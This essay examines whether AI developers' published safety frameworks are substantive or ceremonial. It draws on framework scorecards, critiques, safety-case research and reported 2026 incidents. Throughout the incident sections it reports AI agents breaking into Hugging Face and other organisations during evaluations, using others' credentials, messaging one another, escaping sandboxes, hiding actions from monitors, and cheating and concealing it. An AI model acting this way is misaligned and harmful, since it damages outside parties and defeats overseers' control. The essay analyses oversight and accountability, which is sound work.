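Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ceremonial process, in which the findings hardly matter, returns "acceptable" 95 per cent of the time, and a real one does so 80 per cent of the time. In 200 assessments, half of each kind, 95 of the 175 "acceptable" verdicts would come from ceremonial processes. An "acceptable" verdict therefore raises the chance that the process is ceremonial from 50 to only 54 per cent, so a reader learns almost nothing from it. An adverse verdict is much more informative. Only 5 of the 25 adverse verdicts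 would come from ceremonial processes, so an adverse verdict lowers that chance from 50 to 20 per cent.

A long series of identical verdicts is stronger evidence than a single one. If the verdicts were independent, ten "acceptable" ones in a row would raise the chance that the process is ceremonial from 50 to about 85 per cent. But this depends heavily on how dangerous the models are. If they were mostly harmless, a real process might return "acceptable" as often as a ceremonial one, 95 per cent of the time, and even a hundred such verdicts would not help the reader work out which process produced them.

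Developers also choose what to publish. A conscientious company may find a serious problem, retrain the model and then publish an honest "acceptable" verdict on the repaired version. The adverse verdict exists only in a draft, and unless the company describes what it changed, the published report looks much like a ceremonial one. Some adverse verdicts are also better evidence of a real process than others. A verdict that delays a profitable model by three months is much harder to fake than one about a product the company had already decided to drop.

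## Whether the assessments' claims rest on tested experience

Clarke judged a plan by asking whether anyone had experience of doing what it described. AI developers have plenty of experience with some of what they describe. Testers attack a model's safeguards before release and users attack them every day afterwards, so a claim that a filter blocks most forbidden requests rests on experience, but a claim that the developer could regain control of a system during a catastrophe does not. BP's planners gave sound advice on judging an oil slick by its colour but unsound figures on collecting the oil, and readers of AI risk assessments likewise have to separate tested claims from untested ones.

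### What twelve frameworks leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, gives the most detailed account of what developers' frameworks contain. The researchers scored each company on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework never mentioned the subject and 100 per cent if it could hardly do better. The criteria were weighted by importance, and two further researchers checked every score. The totals run from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

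The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The last column below gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best framework on each criterion.

| Group | What it covers | Median | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which dangers exist and how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable and what measurements would show it | 17% | 39% |
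| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and who hears about it | 20% | 75% |

The researchers call risk analysis and evaluation the weakest group. Its median score is a point higher than risk identification's, but even the imaginary company would score only 39 per cent on it. None of the twelve companies states the risk it will accept as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what chance of such harm it would tolerate.

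The gap between the median and the best combined score suggests two different problems. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company that lacks them has probably chosen not to adopt a mature practice. The methods a company would need for risk analysis, however, may not exist yet. In Clarke's terms, a company without an internal auditor is ignoring experience it could borrow, while one estimating how likely its model is to escape control has little experience to draw on. Anything it writes about that likelihood can only be a symbolic plan, and may be a fantasy document.

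Some of the criteria come close to Clarke's test because they measure whether a company shows in advance that its safeguards are good enough. No company scores above 25 per cent for safeguards against misuse. Amazon scores 50 per cent for security measures because it verifies some of them mathematically. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6 per cent. NVIDIA stands out for promising regular drills to test its emergency plans, the kind of practice Clarke admired in pilots and nuclear operators.

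These scores are limited as evidence. The researchers graded whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A company may also have evidence that it keeps private, so a low score shows only that the company has not given readers tested experience.

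### Whether the frameworks claim too much

The critique published by MIRI argues first that evidence is missing, then that confidence is misplaced. It presents the views of its three authors, not the institute's, and assesses early versions of the frameworks from OpenAI (December 2023) and from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (February and March 2025).

They argue that a test gives a lower bound on a model's abilities. If a model helps a tester plan an attack, it has that ability. If it doesn't help, it may lack the ability, but the tester may also have asked badly, or the model may have hidden what it can do. A developer that relaxes because a score fell below a threshold is therefore treating the score as an upper bound. They illustrate this by inserting missing words into the companies' sentences. For example, where Google DeepMind describes its protections for models that pose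 severe risks, they would change the wording to models that "we assess to" pose such risks.

They also argue that developers set thresholds for the routes to catastrophe they can foresee but make almost no allowance for the ones they can't, and compare this to crossing a minefield by avoiding the mines one can detect and doing some research on better detectors. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand them well enough. They reply that poor understanding is no reason to assume a low risk. SaferAI's scores support this criticism, since no company got more than 10 per cent for having a way to find unknown risks.

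The authors want each developer to publish an estimate of the total risk it creates, including the risk from things it has not thought of. Clarke's work gives some reason for caution. Alyeska's planners had a number for everything, which made their guesses look like knowledge, and an AI developer's estimate could do the same. The authors accept that the first numbers would be guesses and ask developers to explain how they reached them, which Alyeska's planners did not do. The explanations would help critics, but investors and ministers are likely to remember the number and forget how it was reached. The authors' belief that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster also rests on argument rather than experience, although their point about tests holds even if that belief is wrong.

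The developers' best reply is that they promise much less when they set a threshold than Alyeska did in its spill plan. Alyeska told Alaska that it would recover most of a huge spill. In a safety framework, a developer mostly says what it will do if a model turns out to have a certain ability, and often admits how little it knows. Google DeepMind says its thresholds for models that might deceive their developers are exploratory and illustrative. Even the critics credit Anthropic with admitting that no test can be fully trusted, and Google DeepMind with admitting that its monitoring could fail. Clarke would have to classify such passages as symbolic planning, but with its limits honestly stated.

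The reply works less well for the conclusions that developers draw when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated three models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and concluded that the company's safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the danger. OpenAI said it had designed them so that an attacker who completed one step towards severe harm still could not use the model to cause that harm, which is close to a promise of control. It had tested part of this claim, using more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for jailbreaks, the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. That search can show how hard the first step is, but it is much weaker evidence of how the whole chain of safeguards would hold against a skilled group trying to cause mass deaths, which nobody can rehearse in full.

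### Safety cases that start too late

A good safety case would supply an argument that connects the evidence to the conclusion, which many frameworks lack. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name from older industries but left out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system, so a hazard they discover can still change what they build. In most of the AI proposals, developers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety.

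This matters for Clarke's question because AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in dangerous industries. If the AI version omits the work those industries do during design, it is a different practice, and their record doesn't show that it works. Electric utilities made a similar mistake when they planned for a meltdown by adapting plans that had worked for storms.

Feakins and colleagues warn that the result could be "paper safety", in which the document only confirms what the company has already decided. One published sketch gave evidence for its claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence was enough. The Nimrod safety case, which was also written long after the design, suggests that paper safety is a realistic worry.

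But an early start would not create the missing experience. The paper cites a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent of cases to under 1 per cent, and suggests that a developer could accept the rest as residual risk. The reduction is useful, but it was measured in tests, and no one knows how well those predict models' behaviour when the stakes are real.

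The paper also deals with the worst outcomes unconvincingly. It notes that the severity of human extinction would seem to be infinite, and proposes using ALARP to deal with this. But ALARP excuses a company only from precautions whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they reduce, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

Clarke's strongest evidence came from comparing what Alyeska had written with what happened in Prince William Sound. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face allows a similar comparison. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. Agents running Sol also took part and copied some private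 data.

OpenAI published Sol's system card two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. According to the card, cybersecurity tests showed that Sol could find weaknesses and parts of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. The incident does not clearly refute this, because the research model went first and Sol repeated an existing attack. But the card assessed only the models that OpenAI was about to sell, and the greater danger that week came from the research model, which it was not selling. This fits Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety work concentrates on release.

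OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the same emphasis, since it requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. SaferAI's researchers gave OpenAI 40 per cent for describing its security measures but 10 per cent, the lowest score they mention, for stating how strong containment has to be.

In its first statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) still called the test environment "highly isolated", and in August it said that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. There is no reason to doubt that it had, but the tests did not reveal weaknesses that the agents later found. The fact that the isolation had held against earlier models did not show that it would hold against newer ones, much as a record of small spills did not show that a large spill could be handled.

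Other safeguards existed but were not in use. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the protections used on its customers' models because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It also had automated monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but these covered many training runs and most of its internal coding work, not these evaluations. Similarly, Alyeska owned boom but had unloaded it from the barge.

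OpenAI has since calculated how much these safeguards would have helped. It found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during such a test more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitors would have alerted staff over a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both results suggest that the safeguards have some effect, but both come from OpenAI. The second also concerns an incident that its staff had already studied closely, and a monitor will usually do better on a past attack than on a new one.

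### Warnings that did not reach the right people

The prediction about detection was the least successful. In a report on Sol dated 26 June, METR (2026) noted that the model sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught this, because it suggested that the company would also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. Clarke distrusted this kind of inference, from success with a small problem to success with a large one.

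In late May, an internal OpenAI team had already noticed agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity disrupted an internal service. Staff repaired the service and the evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that both missed warnings and failed to act on them.

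METR was partly right, since people did detect the behaviour. But detection helps only if someone who can stop the run hears about it. This looks more like Vaughan's structural secrecy than ceremonial compliance, because one team knew about the messages, another was repairing the service, and each dealt sensibly with the part it could see. NASA's engineers had done much the same with the first damaged O-ring.

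OpenAI had an incident response plan for AI safety. It is now adding clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run, all of which people need to know before an emergency. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it would take the matter to the committees responsible for the Preparedness Framework once the investigation was complete. This suggests, but does not prove, that the framework guided the review of the incident more than the response to it. It modestly supports the prediction that such documents give staff little help during an incident.

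Most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published an independent analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists the analysis at 91 pages and OpenAI's report at 37. The analysis focuses on how the agents worked together, and OpenAI had asked for an examination of only 7 to 13 July, which excludes both the discovery in late May and the alert of 19 July. A company has little reason to invent warnings that it missed, so OpenAI's account is believable, but it doesn't rule out other missed warnings.

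### What the system card got right

OpenAI had described the agents' behaviour fairly well before the attack. In the system card, it reported that Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than the previous model did, and attributed this partly to Sol's persistence when reasoning at length. In one internal case, Sol could not open some files, so it searched for stored login credentials and used them without permission. The card's examples of serious misbehaviour included getting around security controls and uploading private data to unapproved services. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model on long tasks. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the card that Sol had problems with ignoring restrictions and with lying.

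The August findings match this closely. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that those reasoning longest took the greatest liberties. The agents also used login credentials that did not belong to them. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. A purely ceremonial document would be unlikely to contain such an accurate and unflattering description. OpenAI could write that description because it had watched Sol do real work inside the company.

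The card was wrong, or at least too reassuring, to add that the absolute rates were low. To estimate them, OpenAI took records of past coding sessions, had Sol continue each one from a chosen point, and classified what it did next. This measures how often one agent misbehaves at one moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent seriously oversteps its limits in one session out of 10,000. A customer who runs ten sessions a week would see this about once in 19 years, but a developer that runs 5,000 sessions in each evaluation would see it roughly once every two evaluations. If the agents can also share what they find, one agent's success may be enough for all of them.

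OpenAI's evaluators had meant most of these agents to work separately, and the low rate was reassuring only as long as they did and there were few of them. The card said its figures were most useful as a signal about risk inside the company. OpenAI therefore had the relevant warning in writing, but it had no rule requiring it to monitor its own evaluations in response.

### Anthropic's disclosures and what changed afterwards

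On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organizations during evaluations. Anthropic had anticipated something similar in earlier documents. Its March 2025 policy, which MIRI examined, mentioned AI systems that try to subvert their operators' goals, but as a future risk. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised emergency procedures, including pausing training and restricting access to a model. By July 2026 the policy included its threshold for sabotage.

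It is doubtful whether the breaches belong under that threshold. A model that breaks into another company's computers to finish a test has exceeded its permission, but it may still be trying to do what its operators asked. A developer that watches for sabotage could overlook a model that is only too eager, and OpenAI's findings suggest that such a model can do a good deal of damage. The two disclosures make it unlikely that only OpenAI had this weakness. They can't show how widespread it is, because a developer that has not searched its records would not have found any breaches to disclose.

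OpenAI has now had a serious failure that it can use to correct its plans, which Clarke's planners had not. It paused some training, and it requires monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule is an operational plan in Clarke's sense, because staff can rehearse it, time themselves and check whether someone responds at night. It is harder to judge how well the rule would work against a different kind of failure, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

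## Whether published commitments bind the developers

OpenAI set its own 30-minute rule for severe alerts and could presumably drop it. Even a rule that staff can rehearse has no effect once the company sets it aside, so it matters whether developers keep their published commitments when doing so becomes expensive.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises to the Biden administration. Seven companies made the promises in July 2023, eight more did so that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included having people attack their models before release, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could and could not do.

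The researchers turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point on a question if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, Anthropic scored 80 and Apple 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven scores of zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

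A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and score badly. Companies also have a better excuse for saying little about security than about any other subject. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company earned a point on every security question, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. That is a fair reply, but it means the study measures openness and is much weaker evidence of conduct.

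Some scores are probably too generous. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or images could not fail. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse there.

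All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell those models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. This is roughly what Meyer and Rowan would expect, since customers can judge a model's abilities but not the standing of the developer's safety staff.

The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better. If so, a high score may reflect what a company would have done anyway. Testing whether a promise binds requires looking at what the company does when the promise conflicts with its business interests, including whether it rewrites the promise.

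### How often developers change a promise without saying so

Zhu's comparison of loosened and tightened commitments gave the clearest test of decoupling. He collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one numbered or dated version. He traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions, counting any statement in which a developer says it will do something, even if it says only that it "may".

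A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording alone does not count. Zhu classified each material change by what a reader would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the developer mentioned the commitment, or a recognizable group of commitments, but not what had happened to it. All other material changes were classed as silent.

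Microsoft, for example, only partly announced a change to its commitments. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it wrote that it was adjusting the update cadence, which is true but omits that the discussions can now be half as frequent.

Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways, depending on whether a partial announcement counts as silence:

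strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its policy when it revised version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 67 per cent (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only the changes Anthropic did not mention, is 31 per cent (27 of 86). Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

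Developers published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Across those eight, 252 of 392 material changes (64 per cent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient one. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of them.

Anthropic usually shows its changes more fully than it did in February. For five of its seven revisions, including every one after version 3.0, it has published a copy marked with each insertion and deletion. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes. All five were visible in the marked copy, but Anthropic's accompanying text left two of them unclear. Anthropic did not publish a marked copy of the revision to version 3.0, the largest in the collection.

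Of the 306 existing commitments that developers materially changed, 230 (75 per cent) became weaker, disappeared or moved out of the framework. Google DeepMind, for example, had illustrated its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. The next version dropped the number and used "historical rates" as the comparison, though the company said it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. It replaced this promise with a clause that leaves outside testing to its own discretion, and did not mention the change in any of the twelve entries in its changelog.

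Replacing a number in a threshold with a word like "substantially" affects people inside the company as well as readers. An engineer who thinks research has doubled in speed can point to a threshold that mentions doubling. If the threshold says "substantially" instead, she first has to convince her colleagues that doubling qualifies.

The figure of 75 per cent sounds worse than it is because it leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If these are included, 230 of about 480 changes, or 48 per cent, loosened something. An added commitment may matter less than a lost one, so we can't tell from either percentage whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

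### Whether the silence is decoupling

Developers did not announce 70 per cent of the changes that loosened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that tightened one. Zhu interprets this gap as decoupling, because structural secrecy should hide both kinds of change equally. He attributes only the many partial announcements to structural secrecy, since the people who write a changelog remember a revision's themes and overlook individual clauses.

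The result for each revision, on the strict reading, shows how much the argument depends on a few of them.

| Revision | Loosened commitments left silent | Tightened commitments left silent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
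| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| **Total** | **130 of 187 (70%)** | **28 of 54 (52%)** |

In seven of the eight revisions, developers were silent about a larger share of loosened commitments than of tightened ones, but four of those seven contain four or fewer tightened commitments. In Anthropic's revision to version 3.0, the two rates are almost equal, at 77 and 75 per cent. Most of the overall difference comes from Google DeepMind's two revisions. Without them, developers were silent about 107 of 164 loosened commitments (65 per cent) and 22 of 37 tightened ones (59 per cent), and a gap that small could easily be chance.

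The gap also nearly disappears on the lenient reading, where the rates are 33 and 30 per cent, so developers passed over loosened and tightened commitments about equally often. But they were more likely to mention a loosened commitment without saying which way it had changed, as Microsoft did. This may help the case for decoupling a little, because a writer who mentions a change has presumably noticed it. New commitments are harder to reconcile with decoupling. Developers were silent about 62 per cent of them, although a company that wanted to look responsible would surely advertise them.

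Ordinary editing could also produce the pattern. Google DeepMind once listed the sources it would use to monitor a model after release, and later wrote only that it would do "post-market monitoring". Someone shortening a text can drop many such details and remember only having tidied it, whereas tightening a commitment usually means writing a new sentence, which its author is likely to remember. If most loosening happens through this kind of editing, structural secrecy would predict the difference after all.

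The measurements have weaknesses. Zhu held the hypothesis being tested, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases himself. The other coders were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, whose policy was among those they judged. They agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the developer had announced it. On that question, two models' agreement with him fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Re-examining the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64. The gap between loosened and tightened commitments narrowed but remained.

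Zhu has no comparable figures for banks or airlines, so two thirds may be a normal rate of silence for corporate policies. His study is good evidence that readers can't follow these revisions from the developers' own accounts, but it only weakly supports the claim that developers benefit from this in the way Meyer and Rowan described.

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

A company can also loosen a promise openly. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's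 account of the revision.

Version 2.2 still included a more specific commitment to pause. If a model in training turned out to be as capable as one that needed the company's higher security standard, Anthropic would stop training it until that standard was in place. It also promised to delete a model's weights if it could not keep them secure by other means.

Anthropic removed both promises in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

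Anthropic explained the removal at length. It said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels of risk, and to make only unilateral commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It left the remaining safeguards for the whole industry to adopt together, arguing that pausing alone might only let less careful developers take the lead.

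Anthropic told readers that it was giving up commitments it no longer thought it could keep alone. Under decoupling as Meyer and Rowan described it, the company would have kept the impressive promise and quietly ignored it when the time came. Closing the gap between policy and practice by changing the policy was honest, but it didn't help anyone who had relied on the old one.

The timing is harder to defend. A promise to pause places little burden on a company until it has to pause, and Anthropic withdrew this one, by its own account, because the difficult part was approaching. For more than two years, the promise had given the company a good deal of legitimacy. It may also have done some good, since Anthropic said in 2024 that the policy's security targets had helped its security team win arguments. But under the predictions set out earlier, loosening a commitment once it becomes difficult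 to keep counts against recoupling, and it is hard to see this revision as anything else.

The new promise will also rarely apply. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with rivals that close would seldom have clear evidence that they were far behind.

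Zhu complains that Anthropic named whole classes of change without listing the changes in them. Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its commitments on security audits now appeared only in a separate compliance document. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this separate document shows that Anthropic will write one framework for the law and a different one "for real". He values Anthropic's risk reports, which he says often contain things embarrassing to the company, but doubts that anyone could stop a developer that wanted to game such reports.

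### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI made several sacrifices for safety in the summer and autumn of 2026. It first paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause.

OpenAI added on 18 August that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), meeting the new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI said publicly that the risks of developing and testing models internally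 grow with the models' capabilities, and that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*).

Help Net Security attributes the August measures to the break-in and to early evidence that the Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework sets that threshold and requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical abilities. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest controls to work on the model.

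This is the year's best evidence that a published threshold constrained a developer, because a specific finding led to specific restrictions within days. The evidence is weaker because the monitoring that OpenAI extended to Astra was part of its response to that summer's break-in. Without the break-in, the same finding might have led to much less.

The September pause is easier to explain. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming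 training.

An incident plainly caused this pause. OpenAI also changed the work as well as the paperwork, which meets the test that separates honest error from ceremonial compliance. But OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

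An incident does not always lead to a pause, if the contrast in PYMNTS's headline is right. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test, but two weeks later PYMNTS described Meta as accelerating. Meta also has a published framework, so having one doesn't explain the difference either. The main reason may be that the Hugging Face break-in was larger and far better known.

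### Astra's rating and the model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. It said in its announcement that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore restricted the release. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, an Axios report from that month, only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

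Of all these decisions, this one followed the published framework most closely. OpenAI had defined the category in advance, tested the model against it and accepted an unwelcome rating, when it could have disputed what counts as "many" systems or "well-protected" ones. But the rating may also have had some appeal for OpenAI, because customers learned from it that Astra was exceptionally good at security work.

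The rating changed how OpenAI released Astra but did not stop the release, which began two days later. The framework allowed this, because a developer may release a Critical model once its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, so the most important decision stayed with the company that wanted to sell the model.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. Constantin links the rewriting both to the break-in and to Astra nearing the Critical threshold. Anthropic had likewise revised its policy as its models approached the higher levels. A company may revise a rule at such a moment because it has finally learned what the rule should contain, or because it has seen how burdensome the rule will be. OpenAI seems to have moved towards more caution. In its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it describes new safety cases and a demand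 for stronger evidence throughout training that models behave as intended, and says that these requirements slow its releases.

The strongest sign that an internal assessment can stop a release came on 28 September, when OpenAI halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour, and it was still holding the model back in November.

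If the findings hardly mattered, the process would rarely produce such a verdict. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably worth a great deal of money, and OpenAI had rivals ready to take its customers. The reported reason for the verdict was what staff had learned about the model, not a break-in it had already carried out. On this evidence, OpenAI's researchers could raise an objection and have it upheld.

It is less clear whether the published framework helped them win. The reported concern was that the model exceeded its permission, and none of the framework's thresholds covers that. The framework could still have mattered if OpenAI thought its safeguards were insufficient for a model so good at hacking. In its November post, OpenAI said it needed more time to meet "our safety standards", which could mean the framework or something stricter. The decision also came about a week after the September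 escape, when another incident would have been especially embarrassing.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's first pause also followed incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. In February Anthropic had put a promise to delay in its policy, but that promise depended on its lead over competitors, not on what its models did, so it is unlikely to have been the reason for the pause.

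The second pause is more puzzling. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and needed the weeks to reach it. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had caused the delay.

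The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It was moving technical staff to safety and security work and building new systems to protect its model weights. In future it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on the next ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January.

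In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and in November it paused without such a promise. Amodei calls the measures voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time. If his account is right, neither an incident nor a published rule required the delay. Managers who take a danger seriously can evidently act on it without a written commitment. It also follows that a less worried chief executive could have started the run in November without breaking any promise.

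The decision may not have been quite as free as Amodei suggests. Incidents at several developers had alarmed the public since July, and in September he had called for the whole industry to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, whom it had once counted as its closest allies. An announcement that answered them would have been useful to Anthropic whatever its effect on the model. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

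It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A six-week delay matters in a close race, and Amodei calls it a substantial sacrifice. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only eleven days, rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, a gain of roughly $200 billion for a company worth about $1.3 trillion. Investors also rewarded the empty incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied. One day's trading in a new share is weak evidence, and investors may have been responding to something else. But if investors reward announcements of caution, an announcement alone does not show that a developer has given something up.

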